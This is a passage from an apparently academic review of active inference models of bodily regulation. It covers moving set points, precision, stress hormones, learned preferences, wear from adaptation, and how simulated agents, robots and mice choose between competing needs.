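p(x(t)) = N(μ_prior(φ₁(t)), 1/π_prior(φ₂(t)))

The predictions φ₁ and φ₂ vary over time, so the set point and its precision can too. When the higher level changes the set point, the body is in error relative to the new value and the reflex removes the error, so the higher level doesn't have to specify any action. This arrangement comes from perceptual control theory, which William Powers developed in the 1970s. In that theory, each level of a control hierarchy acts by setting the goal of the level below. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* compares this to movement. On that view, the brain sends the spinal cord predictions of what the muscles' stretch receptors will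 signal, and reflexes make the predictions come true. Autonomic reflexes would do the same for blood pressure and blood sugar.

In the simulation by Stephan and colleagues, the first perturbation pushes the variable x down and the reflex restores it. The higher level then predicts more pushes in the same direction and raises the set point from 1 to 2, so x rises without any change in sensory input. If the next push acts at once, x falls to about 0.5. With the original set point, it would have fallen to −0.5, close to a critical threshold. When the higher level predicts a safe period, it returns the set point to 1.

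Before the last perturbation, the higher level expects a push but can't predict its direction. If it moved the set point to 2, a downward push would leave x at 0.5, but an upward push would take it to 3.5. An agent minimizes its average squared deviation from the original value by shifting its set point by the average expected push, with the sign reversed. For a push that is equally likely to go either way, this average is zero, so the higher level leaves the set point alone and raises the precision from 1 to 4. The higher precision doesn't prevent the error, but it makes the body recover four times as fast, which helps if another push follows.

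The simulation has no working higher level. Stephan and colleagues chose when the predictions arrive, so it shows the benefit of a good forecast but does not show how an agent would learn to make one.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, apply the scheme to an animal that notices a predator. Its body prepares to flee before anything has gone wrong inside it. The new bodily state is surprising by the body's usual standards, and local reflexes cannot remove the surprise because the higher level is maintaining that state. The animal tolerates this surprise because being eaten would depart much further from the states it expects.

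One could object that the animal is still only reacting, just to an event outside its body instead of inside it. Corcoran and colleagues reply that the response counts as allostasis because it prepares for future conditions and comes before any internal disturbance. That is reasonable as a definition, but the objection shows that a response can anticipate a need and still be as automatic as a reflex.

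### Eating is too slow for a reflex

Sweating can cool an overheated animal, but no autonomic reflex will bring it food. The animal has to use its muscles to eat, and Pezzulo and colleagues point out that the pathways carrying signals from the organs and from the muscles are not directly connected at the lower levels of the nervous system. Low glucose therefore cannot trigger leg movements by reflex, the way a stretched tendon triggers a knee jerk. A higher level has to combine the bodily signal with information about the world and then send down predictions of movement.

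Even if low glucose could trigger eating directly, the delay before food reaches the blood would make the reflex a poor regulator. For example, an agent's glucose might start at its set point of 10 and fall by 1 unit per step, while each snack adds 3 units four steps after the agent eats it. If the agent eats whenever its glucose is below 10, it eats at 9, 8, 7 and 6 before any snack takes effect. The first snack then raises glucose to 8, which is still below 10, so the agent eats a fifth time. As the other snacks take effect, glucose climbs to 16. It then falls again, and the cycle repeats every 15 steps.

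Now suppose the agent remembers its snacks and knows how long digestion takes. It predicts its glucose four steps ahead, counting the snacks it is still digesting, and eats only if the level would otherwise be below 10. Its glucose dips to 7 at the start, before any snack can raise it, and stays between 10 and 12 from the fifth step on. The set point and the snacks are the same as before, so the improvement comes entirely from the agent's model of digestion.

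Pezzulo and colleagues propose that animals learn models of this kind, which link what they do and sense now to later states of the body. In their example, the sight of a burger predicts a taste, a grasping movement and eventually more glucose in the blood. The animal can then treat "not eating yet" as an error and remove it by eating. This error, which it can correct within seconds, is a proxy for the error in blood glucose. On their account, the animal regulates a homeostatic variable by controlling sensorimotor states.

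Proxies also help an agent that plans. If the snacking agent could look only three steps ahead, it would predict the same glucose whether it ate or not, and would have no reason to eat. A preference for a full stomach would give it a reason, much as intermediate goals helped the agents on Torresan and colleagues' grid. But a proxy works only while it still predicts what the agent needs. An agent that had learned to expect glucose from a sweet taste would run short of glucose if it ate only calorie-free sweetener.

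Pezzulo and colleagues use such models to explain why animals normally eat well before low glucose becomes dangerous. They also apply the idea to forms of control that psychologists usually treat as separate. An innate reflex responds to food in the mouth. Through Pavlovian conditioning, a bell that regularly precedes food comes to trigger salivation, and the release of hormones such as insulin and ghrelin can be conditioned too. A habit is a learned action triggered by a familiar stimulus, whereas a goal-directed action depends on the outcome the animal expects. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that all of these reduce prediction errors, using models that predict further ahead at each level, whereas the standard view is that they rest on different computations. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar hierarchy, from sweating to seeking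 shelter or buying an umbrella.

The standard test for telling a habit from a goal-directed action is to devalue the outcome, for instance by letting an animal eat its fill of a food, and then check whether the animal still works to get that food. Goal-directed behaviour changes at once, but a habit continues until the animal has relearned it.

### Three generative models

Tschantz, Barca and colleagues (2022) built separate generative models for homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control in *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using Active Inference*. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) review the simulations in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* and call them a proof of principle.

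The homeostatic model is a predictive coding network, which compares the signals it predicts with the signals it receives and reduces the difference. Its set point is a prior belief about the state of the body. When the interoceptive signal departs from this set point, the network responds with an autonomic action that brings the body back. In the simulation, this reactive control worked as long as the precisions were suitable. Unlike the belief in Stephan and colleagues' reflex, the belief in this network can change, so the network can reduce an error either by acting or by revising the belief.

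In the allostatic model, the agent also infers something about its surroundings, and the set point depends on what it infers. An exteroceptive cue (one from outside the body) changes the set point before the body has changed, so the autonomic action starts earlier. The simulation produced simple anticipatory responses in this way.

The benefit of such a response depends on how reliable the cue is. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that its surroundings are about to warm its body by one degree. Lowering the set point by 0.8 degrees in advance reduces the average squared deviation from 0.8 to 0.16. But one time in five the warmth doesn't come, and the agent is left 0.8 degrees too cold.

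For goal-directed control, Tschantz and colleagues connected a predictive coding network to a planner that uses the A, B, C and D arrays. The planner has a fixed preference for a body temperature of zero, on the model's own scale. It predicts the temperature each available action would produce and chooses by comparing these predictions with zero, so it can act on a deviation before it happens. The action need not be autonomic. *Modeling and controlling the body in maladaptive ways* gives the widening of blood vessels as an example of an autonomic reflex and drinking as one of an allostatic or goal-directed action.

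Tschantz and colleagues start from the premise that all interoceptive control reduces the gap between expected and actual bodily sensations. Their simulations show that this premise is compatible with late correction, early correction and planning, so it cannot explain why a particular agent uses one of these and not another. The differences in behaviour come from what the modellers put into each generative model, so the models are more useful than the premise for designing experiments. Tschantz and colleagues offer them as a source of predictions about the bodily and brain signals that should accompany each form of control.

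### When the belief changes and the body doesn't

If a body is at 39°C and its set point is 37°C, an agent with a changeable belief can reduce the error by cooling down or by revising the belief. How much of each it does depends on precision. A small model shows how this works. Let y be the sensed temperature, m the believed temperature, π_s the precision of the bodily signal and π_p the precision of the set point. Leaving out constants, the free energy is

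F = ½ π_s (y − m)² + ½ π_p (m − 37)²

The belief settles at the precision-weighted average of 37 and y. The agent also acts on the body to reduce F, and the strength of this cooling is π_s (y − m). For a sensed temperature of 39°C, the results are:

| Agent | π_s | π_p | Believed temperature | Strength of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 38.0°C | 4.0 |
| Imprecise bodily signal | 0.25 | 4 | 37.1°C | 0.5 |
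| Imprecise set point | 4 | 0.25 | 38.9°C | 0.5 |

The agent with the imprecise signal treats the high reading as noise and believes that its temperature is nearly normal, so it barely cools itself. The agent with the imprecise set point believes, almost correctly, that it is at 38.9°C, but it cools itself just as little because that temperature hardly conflicts with its loose expectations. If the surroundings kept heating the body at a rate of 1 on the same scale, the balanced agent would settle at 37.5°C, while either of the others would settle above 41°C, which could be fatal.

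Whyte and colleagues describe two failures in simulations by Tschantz and colleagues. Changing the precision of interoceptive errors changed how sensitive the agent was to its body, and some settings led it to miss adjustments it needed to make. When the prior over the set point was too imprecise compared with the expected bodily signals, the agent revised its belief about the set point itself.

That second failure is easy to confuse with allostasis because the set point moves in both. In allostasis, a forecast moves the set point, and the reflex then brings the body to the new value. In the failure, the current reading moves the set point towards where the body already is, so the reflex has little to correct.

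The effect of low sensory precision also depends on the model's equations. Stephan and colleagues note that in their scheme, reducing sensory precision stops the belief from changing but doesn't affect the action, because only the precision of the prior appears in the equation for action. In the small model above, the same reduction weakens the action to about an eighth. The claim that low interoceptive precision impairs regulation, or that it protects regulation from noisy evidence, therefore means little unless the model is specified.

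*In the Body's Eye* (2022) tests a loss of precision in a simulated heart. The agent infers whether its heart is contracting or filling, and whether the picture in front of it is arousing. The type of picture influences the heartbeat the agent selects. In turn, the agent gives less weight to what it sees while it infers that its heart is contracting. A signal of contraction multiplies the odds of contraction by nine if the heartbeat signal is right 90% of the time, but carries no information if it is right only 50% of the time.

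Whyte and colleagues report that arousing pictures made the simulated heart speed up immediately. Reducing the precision of the cardiac signal led to more false inferences, including what they call "psychosomatic hallucinations". In this model, the phase of the heartbeat controls how much weight the agent gives to visual evidence, so a mistake about the heart can also distort what it infers about the picture.

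### Planning ahead or moving the set point

An agent can prevent errors by planning further ahead with fixed preferences, or by moving its set point before a need arises. The two can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent prefers a temperature of 37°C, with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and knows that heat will warm it by 1.5 degrees at the next step. If it does nothing, the penalty for the deviation will be 4.5 nats. If it first cools itself by 0.75 degrees, the penalty is about 1.1 nats before the heat arrives and the same after, roughly 2.3 in total. An agent that plans ahead therefore cools itself to 36.25°C, even though its preferred temperature is still 37°C.

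When the planner cools itself before the heat arrives, its set point seems to an observer to have dropped. Gordon's test, based on whether the body opposes or promotes a change, can't distinguish the two cases. If someone warmed the planner back to 37°C before the heat arrived, it would cool itself again, just as an agent with a lower set point would. A better test, which applies the devaluation test to temperature, is to change what the agent knows about the future. Once the planner learns that it will be in the shade, it has no reason to cool itself in advance, whereas an agent whose set point follows a learned cue will keep cooling whenever the cue appears until it relearns what the cue means.

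Raising the set point of the snacking agent's simple reflex from 10 to 14 would keep its glucose from falling below 10, but glucose would swing as widely as before and would now reach 20. The agent that allowed for digestion kept its glucose between 10 and 12 with the original set point. Moving a set point away from one limit brings it closer to the other, so the change is worthwhile only if the danger lies mostly in one direction.

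Planning takes more computation than following a rule that links a cue to a set point, because a planning agent has to compare policies. If it chooses between eating and not eating at each step, it has 16 policies to compare over four steps and nearly 17 million over 24. Planning adds little for regular events such as nightfall, which call for the same preparation every time. An agent can also combine the methods by planning its behaviour and adjusting its set points to suit, as a person might when preparing for a race.

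Corcoran and colleagues illustrate planning with a hungry person who can order fast food or buy ingredients and cook. Fast food would satisfy the hunger sooner. They explain the choice to cook by what the person expects over a longer period, including benefits to health, finances and social life. This explanation works only if the person also cares about health, money or company. If satisfying hunger were the only preference, the person would choose the faster meal however far ahead they looked. A modeller therefore has to write those other preferences into the model.

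Corcoran and colleagues then ask which kinds of anticipation require an agent to consider actions it may not take, which they call counterfactual inference. They compare three imaginary creatures. The simplest, loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*, expects to be surrounded by nutrients. It can swim straight on or tumble into a random new direction. If its prediction error has fallen since the last sample, it keeps swimming, and if the error has risen, it tumbles. This usually takes it towards food, although it predicts nothing about where either action will lead. With no record of earlier samples, it may also tumble out of a rich patch because of one noisy reading. (Real *E. coli* are more capable, since they combine information over time.)

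A creature with a hierarchical model can do better, because slow changes at the higher level set the context for fast ones below. It can follow the cycle of day and night and adjust its metabolism before dawn. Corcoran and colleagues classify this as allostasis. They reserve the word "cognition" for creatures that can also compare different courses of action, which this one cannot. Comparing them requires a model of what would follow from each, so that the creature can calculate their expected free energies. The meaning of "cognition" is contested, but the differences between the three kinds of model don't depend on it.

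Changing a set point in response to a cue therefore doesn't require counterfactual inference, but choosing between two meals by their expected consequences does. A creature that doesn't compare alternatives can also act early without changing a set point. The rise in insulin at the sight of food, for example, requires neither a plan nor a new set point. Corcoran and colleagues give the example of a rabbit whose daily rhythm leads it to forage at times that balance food against the risk from predators. The rabbit may never weigh the two, because evolution could have built the balance into its rhythm. Early action alone is thus weak evidence that an animal or a simulated agent plans.

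## What happens when the set point itself adapts?

In the simulation by Stephan and colleagues, the modellers decided when the set point would move. In *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework*, Imran Khan and Robert Lowe let the agent's own stress move it. Their agent survived more than twice as long with a moving set point as with a fixed one. The reason is less clear, partly because their printed equation moves the set point in the opposite direction from the one they describe.

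### An agent with a stress hormone

The agent has two needs, energy and company, and each has a level between 0 and 1. Both levels fall by 0.03 at every step, and both start with a set point of 0.7. If energy reaches 0, the agent dies. Eating adds 0.4 to energy if food is present, and playing adds 0.4 to the social level if a friend is present. Food and friends each turn up by chance in one step out of five. The third action, exploring, adds nothing to either level but guarantees that food and a friend will both be present at the next step.

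The agent observes its energy and social levels only indirectly. It receives a "tummy rumble" whenever energy is below its set point and a loneliness signal whenever the social level is below its set point. Two other signals indicate whether food and a friend are present. The agent infers from these signals whether it is hungry, playful or satisfied, and it selects an action by expected free energy. It prefers to have no rumble and, less strongly, no loneliness.

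Stress enters through a simulated hormone that Khan and Lowe call cortisol. Its change from one step to the next is

CTₜ − CTₜ₋₁ = (Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁) + [1 − (Pₘₐₓ − Pₘᵢₙ)]

S is the surprise of the current observations, and Pₘₐₓ and Pₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest probabilities that the agent gives to its three actions. Cortisol therefore rises when events become more surprising. It also rises with indecision, which is 0 if the agent is certain what to do and 1 if all three actions look equally good. The change in cortisol then moves the set point for energy, d:

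dₜ = dₜ₋₁ / (1 + CTₜ − CTₜ₋₁)

The preference for "no rumble" stays fixed, but the energy level at which the rumble starts changes. With energy at 0.75 and a set point of 0.70, the agent has no rumble and no reason to eat. If the set point rises to 0.81, the same energy produces a rumble, and the agent infers that it is hungry. Its C array has not changed, and it receives no signal that the threshold has moved. Khan and Lowe accurately describe cortisol as adjusting the value associated with the prior preference, but the adjustment happens in the simulated body and does not change the generative model.

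### Four versions of the agent

Khan and Lowe compared four versions, running each 10 times for up to 300 steps. The first has a fixed set point and doesn't learn. The second learns what its actions lead to by updating its B array. The third has a moving set point but doesn't learn. The fourth has both a moving set point and learning, and cortisol slows its learning by scaling the learning rate of 0.05 by (1 − CT).

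Viability is the share of the 300 steps that the agent survived, and comfort measures how close both levels stayed to their set points. Multiplying the average set point by the relative energy gives a rough figure for the energy each agent actually had:

| Agent | Viability (± standard error) | Average set point for energy | Energy relative to set point | Approximate energy | Comfort | Mean cortisol |
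|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set point | 41 ± 7% | 0.70 | 69% | 0.48 | 49% | 0.27 |
| Fixed set point, learning | 68 ± 7% | 0.70 | 111% | 0.78 | 75% | 0.35 |
| Moving set point | 89 ± 4% | 0.81 | 82% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.30 |
| Moving set point, learning | 96 ± 4% | 0.76 | 108% | 0.82 | 81% | 0.49 |

Among the agents that don't learn, moving the set point raised viability by 48 percentage points, about six times the standard error of the difference, which is a large effect even with 10 runs. The seven-point gap between the last two agents is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that learning helps an agent whose set point already moves.

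The first agent died because of what it chose to do, not because food was scarce. When its energy drops just below 0.70, it has about 23 steps left, and the chance that no food appears in that time is roughly 0.6%. It played in 87% of steps, ate in 13% and never explored, and it tended to eat only when it was very sure it was hungry. The agent with the moving set point and no learning had almost the same mix, with 85% play, 15% eating and no exploring, so its advantage probably came from when it ate. A rumble that starts at 0.81 comes about four steps earlier than one that starts at 0.70, which could help an agent that is slow to recognise its own hunger.

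If that is right, a fixed set point of 0.81 might have worked just as well, but none of the four agents had one. The agent also had little to adapt to. Food appeared at random but always with the same probability, so the best set point presumably stayed the same throughout a run. The experiment shows that this agent did better when its set point moved, but not whether the improvement came from the movement itself or from ending up with a higher set point.

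### Why did the set point rise?

The printed rule lowers the set point when cortisol rises; for example, a 0.2 increase in cortisol lowers it from 0.70 to 0.58. But the average set point rose to 0.81 in one version and 0.76 in the other.

One possible explanation is in the arithmetic of the rule. When cortisol comes back down by 0.2, the set point becomes 0.58/0.8, or about 0.73, which is higher than where it began. In general, a rise of x followed by an equal fall multiplies the set point by

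1 / [(1 + x)(1 − x)] = 1 / (1 − x²)

This is always greater than 1, so fluctuation in cortisol alone pushes the set point upward. Four swings of 0.2 would raise it from 0.70 to about 0.82, and nine would take it past 1, the top of the energy scale, where the rumble would never stop. With swings of 0.05, reaching 0.81 would take about 58. On this explanation, the agent acquired its larger energy reserve as a side effect of dividing instead of subtracting.

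The other possibility is a misprint. Khan and Lowe write that early rises in cortisol raised the set point, which made the agent eat more, and that the set point came down later as cortisol fell. Multiplying by the bracket instead of dividing by it would produce exactly that pattern. Their description therefore makes a misprint the more likely explanation, though only the simulation's code could confirm it.

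The code must contain something that the printed equations leave out. In those equations, indecision is never negative, so it can only add to cortisol, and the changes in surprise cancel out over time. Cortisol would therefore keep rising unless the agent were always certain what to do. The reported averages lie between 0.27 and 0.49, so the program probably limits or rescales cortisol. A later model with several agents, from Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, also lowers the set point as stress rises, but it does so by subtraction, pulls the set point back towards 0.7 and keeps it between 0.5 and 1.0.

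Raising the set point builds a reserve against shortage. Lowering it saves energy if the body then uses less, as when a hibernating animal lets its temperature fall. In the 2024 model, energy drops by 0.03 per step whatever the set point is, so lowering the set point would save no energy and would only delay the warning that energy is low.

### Preferences learned by counting

Khan and Lowe leave the preference alone and move the threshold behind it. Other modellers let experience change the preference distribution itself, most simply by counting. The agent starts with a count of one for each outcome, adds to the count whenever it observes that outcome, and takes the share of each count as its preferred probability:

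C(o) = c(o) / Σ c(o′)

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, tried this on a frozen lake of nine tiles, one of which hid a hole and another a Frisbee. An agent that falls into the hole can't leave, so it keeps observing the hole until the episode ends. In ten runs, the agents started with no preferences, and some came to prefer the Frisbee and others the hole, depending on what they had encountered. In another ten runs, the agent learned about the lake while it learned its preferences. It explored at first, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

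They count the hole-seeking agent as successful because it has learned a consistent way of behaving and keeps to it. They also argue that the outcomes an agent can achieve support its viability because it can achieve them. A hole on this lake does the agent no harm, but the second argument fails for an agent with a body, because starvation is also an outcome it can achieve.

The glucose agent from earlier shows what could go wrong. Its preferences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for low, normal and high glucose are equivalent to counts of 1, 8 and 1. After ten readings of low glucose, the counts are 11, 8 and 1, and the preferences become 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. With the same predictions as before, the risk of resting drops from 0.75 nats to about 0.01, while the risk of foraging rises from 0.05 to 0.26. The agent used to forage when it was hungry, but it would now rather rest because the low readings have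 made low glucose its most preferred state.

Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by clamping innate preferences. A modeller can combine the two approaches by clamping the preference for normal glucose and letting the agent learn preferences for the places or foods that lead to it. Reweighting preferences according to current need, as in the model by Grimbly and colleagues, raises the separate problem of how to choose between needs.

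Learned preferences can also make an agent passive. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to model an agent's surroundings, then held it fixed and let only the agent's preferences change over 50 episodes. On a larger frozen lake whose layout stayed the same, the agent grew more certain of what it preferred and kept to a small area. When the layout changed every 20 steps, it explored widely. When the layout changed at every step, it went back to satisfying its preferences and headed for one of two favourite places whatever the map looked like.

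In a second environment, a three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles, the agents developed a strong preference for looking at grey walls. The walls filled much of what they saw, so the counts for grey grew quickly. Agents that started beside a wall stayed there. The same paper concludes that a designer who gives up the reward signal also gives up the one clear means of controlling what the agent does, and it advises against using the method for autonomous vehicles.

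A designer who wants to keep that control can supply the preferences in other ways. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a survey of active inference with neural networks, describes giving the agent snapshots of the desired outcome or reusing a reward function from reinforcement learning. Few implementations have used snapshots, which are easy to provide but hard for an agent to match when each observation is a detailed image.

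### Measuring success against a moving standard

Deviation from the set point is a poor measure of success once the set point can move, because the error can shrink while the body stays the same. This happened in the simulations by Tschantz and colleagues when an imprecise set point moved toward the current bodily signal.

The first of Khan and Lowe's agents has an average energy of about 0.48, which is 69% of its target when the set point is 0.70. If the set point were 0.48, the same energy would count as 100%, and the agent would have no rumble even though it would be 16 steps from death.

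The measures also diverge in the actual results, though less dramatically. The learning agent with a fixed set point kept its energy at 111% of the target, while the agent with a moving set point and no learning kept its energy at only 82% but lived longer. With a moving set point, the agent without learning scored higher on comfort than the one with learning, 96% to 81%, although the one with learning survived at least as long. The agent with learning had let its social level run low, which lowers comfort but can't kill it.

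Khan and Lowe sensibly treat viability as their main measure. Survival doesn't depend on where the set point is, and an agent can't improve it by expecting less. The measure is coarse, though, because it doesn't distinguish an agent that spends 300 steps near death from one that is never in danger. Reporting energy on its original scale would help, as would reporting how long the agent spent close to the lethal limit.

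A set point that moves upward can cause harm too. *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which cocaine raises an internal variable, probably the background level of dopamine in the brain's striatum. Reward is how much closer this variable gets to its set point. Each dose also raises the set point a little, and abstinence slowly lowers it.

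With one hour of access a day, the set point has time to recover before the next session. With six hours, it doesn't fully recover, so it climbs from day to day and intake climbs with it. The body eliminates a fixed proportion of the drug per hour, so holding the variable twice as high takes twice as much cocaine. In the simulation, escalation began only when daily access exceeded about three hours. Real rats behave similarly, and those with six hours of access ended up taking about three times as much as those with one.

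Within a session, the simulated animal takes an initial burst of doses, reaches its set point and then stays close to it, so it regulates itself very well as measured by deviation from the set point. Researchers disagree about whether a shifting set point causes the escalation in rats. *The dark side of emotion* describes experiments in which rats with long access to the drug needed more and more electrical brain stimulation to find it rewarding, and this change began before their drug intake rose. *Incentive Salience, not Psychomotor Sensitization or Tolerance, Drives Escalation of Cocaine Self-Administration* instead attributes escalation to the rats' growing attraction to the drug and its cues.

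### The cost of adapting

Khan and Lowe's model doesn't include wear, and a run of 300 steps could be too short to show it anyway, because wear takes time to build up. They acknowledge that prolonged stress harms real bodies, and they use average cortisol as a rough measure of the strain behind each agent's performance. By that measure they prefer the moving set point without learning, at 0.30, to the version with learning, at 0.49 (their text gives 0.41). But cortisol never damages the simulated agent, so the agent has no reason to keep it low. Khan repeats in the later paper that adaptation doesn't come "for free", and again leaves its drawbacks to future work.

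This kind of harm has been measured in animals. *Activation of the sympathetic-adrenal-medullary system increases DNA damage* reports an experiment on wild house sparrows brought into captivity. Some received a beta-blocker, a drug that blunts the effects of adrenaline, at capture and for the next three days. On day three, treated and untreated birds had similar levels of DNA damage. By the end of two weeks, the treated birds had less, because damage had risen only in the untreated birds. Measuring damage soon after a stress response starts can therefore miss its later effects.

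In *Chronic Predation Risk Reduces Escape Speed by Increasing Oxidative Damage*, Janssens and Stoks (2014) found that damselfly larvae living under constant threat from predators swam more slowly when they had to escape. Their protective response to the threat had damaged their tissues and made them easier to catch.

Benthem de Grave, Hasselman and Bijleveld (2022), in *From work stress to disease*, turned this kind of wear into equations. Cortisol, C, rises with stressful events and decays with a half-life of roughly 60 to 90 minutes. It produces a reversible strain, S, and strain above a threshold ε produces a permanent load, L:

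dS/dt = −ρS + C

dL/dt = 0 if S < ε, and S − ε otherwise

The constant ρ is the speed of recovery. When the load passes a second threshold, the simulated person falls ill. The modellers compare this to a rubber band, which returns to its original shape after a small stretch, stays deformed after a larger one and eventually tears.

The threshold makes average cortisol an unreliable guide to wear. Suppose ρ is 0.5 per hour and ε is 4. A body with constant cortisol of 1.5 settles at a strain of 3 and never accumulates any load. A body that alternates between 12 hours at 3 and 12 hours at 0 has the same average, but its strain climbs towards 6 and passes the threshold a little over two hours into each stressful period. In this model, the height and duration of the peaks would matter more than the average, so the cortisol averages of Khan and Lowe's agents can't show which of them would wear out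 first.

A normal cortisol level may hide the drawbacks of adapting to chronic stress. Rao and Androulakis (2019), in *Allostatic adaptation and personalized physiological trade-offs in the circadian regulation*, model a stress system that adapts to chronic stress so that its hormone output stays near the usual level. This protects the tissues that respond to the hormone but involves trade-offs elsewhere in the system.

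Benthem de Grave and colleagues tested their equations on 5,000 simulated people for each of 27 combinations of recovery speed and thresholds. They compared the results with a meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people, in which those with high job strain had about 1.33 times the risk of cardiovascular disease. Because the thresholds and recovery speed are arbitrary, the model can reproduce the direction of this relationship but not its size.

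It did so reliably only under the assumption that people with more stressful working days also have a larger surge of cortisol around waking. Some evidence supports this, as people have higher morning peaks on weekdays than at weekends, and competitive dancers have higher ones on competition days than on training days. Without the assumption, the relationship appeared only for some settings, and in those an unrealistic share of the simulated population fell ill.

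The reason is that most of the load built up during the morning peak, before the day's stressful events began. In this model, preparing for stress does more damage than responding to it, and the preparation adds load even if the stress never comes. This complicates Sterling's argument that anticipation is the efficient way to regulate a body.

If such a load were added to Khan and Lowe's agent, it could kill the agent at a threshold, as illness does here, or raise the energy lost at each step above 0.03. With the higher energy loss, an agent that had adapted too often would need more food, which might eventually cancel the benefit of its larger reserve.

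## Which bodily need should come first?

An agent with several bodily needs can usually meet only one at a time. Khan and Lowe's agent had an easy version of this problem, because it would die from leaving only one of its two needs unmet. Tyrrell (1993) describes a harder case, a zebra that is short of food and water and can see a predator nearby. It can graze, walk to a water hole or stand still, but each choice leaves some other danger unaddressed.

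Fixed preferences already partly determine which need comes first. If every need has a Gaussian preference around its set point, a planner adds up the penalties for all the deviations. Bringing a need from four standard deviations off to three reduces the total penalty by 3.5 nats, while bringing one from two to one reduces it by only 1.5. Other things being equal, the agent therefore reduces the larger deviation first.

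But adding up penalties ignores the fact that a single failure is fatal. Suppose hunger and thirst each kill at four standard deviations from the preferred level. With both at three, the total penalty is 9 nats. With thirst at four and hunger at one, it is 8.5, so the planner prefers a fatal lack of water to a survivable shortage of both food and water. A fixed preference for something in the world, such as finding water, has a different weakness, because it is equally strong whether or not the agent is thirsty.

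### Deficits and cues

*Hedonic quality or reward?* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2016) studies the simplest version of this question, which roboticists call the two-resource problem. An agent has two needs and can die if either goes unmet. It has to decide which of two resources to consume and when.

In 1997 David McFarland and Emmet Spier proposed a rule that needs no planning. The agent works out a product for each need i and serves the need with the largest one:

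dᵢ × cᵢ

Here d is the deficit and c is the cue, the strength of the sensory evidence that the remedy is available. An animal that is slightly more thirsty than hungry will eat if it is next to food and far from water. The product fails when a robot has a nearly flat battery and no charging station in view, because its energy product is then zero and it carries on working. McFarland and Spier fixed this with a small constant cue, which represents the assumption that a charger exists somewhere.

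Lewis and Cañamero avoid the flaw by adding the deficit on its own:

motivationᵢ = dᵢ + α dᵢ cᵢ

They put this rule into a small humanoid robot that walks around an arena looking for red balls (food) and green balls (drink). Each deficit rises by 0.4 per second, and the robot dies if either one reaches 100. Each bite or sip lowers the corresponding deficit by 10. The factor α sets how much weight the rule gives to visible resources. In one version, α rises when a simulated pleasure hormone signals that things have started to improve, for instance because the robot has begun to eat.

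The rule can still lead to a dangerous choice near a limit. With α at 1, a robot with a thirst of 95, a hunger of 50, a food cue of 1 and no water in sight has a motivation of 100 to eat and 95 to drink. It eats, although it is 12.5 seconds from dying of thirst.

Mice show something like this weighting of cues by need. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water, and recorded from their midbrain dopamine neurons. In hungry mice, the food tone produced a peak response of 7.6 on a standardised scale and the water tone 4.6. In thirsty mice, the figures were 4.4 for food and 8.4 for water. Most of the neurons responded to both tones, so the need seems to adjust a shared response rather than switch on a separate set of cells. However, these results don't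 fit a strict product, under which the water tone would produce almost no response in a mouse that had been free to drink.

### The cost of switching

An agent that always serves its larger deficit can starve even when food and water are both plentiful. Suppose it loses one unit of food and one of water at every step, and the food and water are four steps apart. Each bite or sip takes one step and restores five units. If the two deficits start within five units of each other, one bite makes thirst the larger deficit, so the agent walks to the water. One sip then makes hunger the larger, and it walks back. Each round trip takes ten steps and uses ten units of each store, but restores only five. To keep its stores from shrinking, the agent has to take at least three bites or sips per visit.

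The cue helps here by keeping the agent at the food longer. In Lewis and Cañamero's formula, if α is 1 and the cue is 1 for the food beside the agent and 0 for the distant water, the agent stays until its thirst is more than twice its hunger. Starting from deficits of 40 each, it takes five bites before it leaves. But it would also take five if the water were 20 steps away, when it would need at least 14 per visit to break even. This illustrates Wawerla and Vaughan's (2008) objection, in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, that the rule is reactive and so cannot cope with what the agent loses by switching between behaviours.

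Mice keep seeking the same reward even when switching takes almost no effort. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) held hungry and thirsty mice with their heads still in front of two spouts, one with liquid food and one with water. The mouse's first lick in each trial determined which reward it got. This is a version of Buridan's ass, the donkey that philosophers imagined stuck between food and water because it wanted both equally.

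Over 22 sessions, the 15 mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then switched suddenly. The fitted chance of a switch was about 6% per choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than the mouse's needs did. An agent that drew a fresh policy at every step from two equally good ones would repeat itself only half the time. Richman and colleagues explain the pattern with a brain state that drifts randomly over a landscape of hills and valleys, whose shape depends on the animal's needs. Need makes one valley deeper, but the state still crosses between valleys at random times.

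Some competing needs, such as social contact, are not lethal if unmet. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that male mice gave up social contact for food as they got hungrier, and that stimulating hunger neurons in well-fed mice had a similar effect.

### Attending to a need or wanting its remedy

A thirsty active-inference agent can put thirst first by sensing it more accurately, while sensing other things less accurately, or by strengthening its preference for water. Grimbly and colleagues call the first method likelihood precision and the second preference reweighting. Sensing more accurately is a form of attention in this literature. *Contextual perception under active inference*, for example, treats attention as inferring how precise each sensory signal is and giving less weight to irrelevant ones.

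The methods act on different arrays. Precision changes A, which links hidden states to observations, while reweighting changes C, the preferences. Writing out the prediction inside expected free energy shows where each array enters:

G(π) = D_KL[Σₛ A(o | s) Q(s | π) ‖ C(o)] + E_Q(s | π)[H[A(o | s)]]

| Step in the agent's calculation | Uses A | Uses C |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the present state of the body | Yes | No |
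| Predicting what a policy will lead it to observe | Yes | No |
| Comparing the prediction with what it wants | No | Yes |
| Working out ambiguity | Yes | No |
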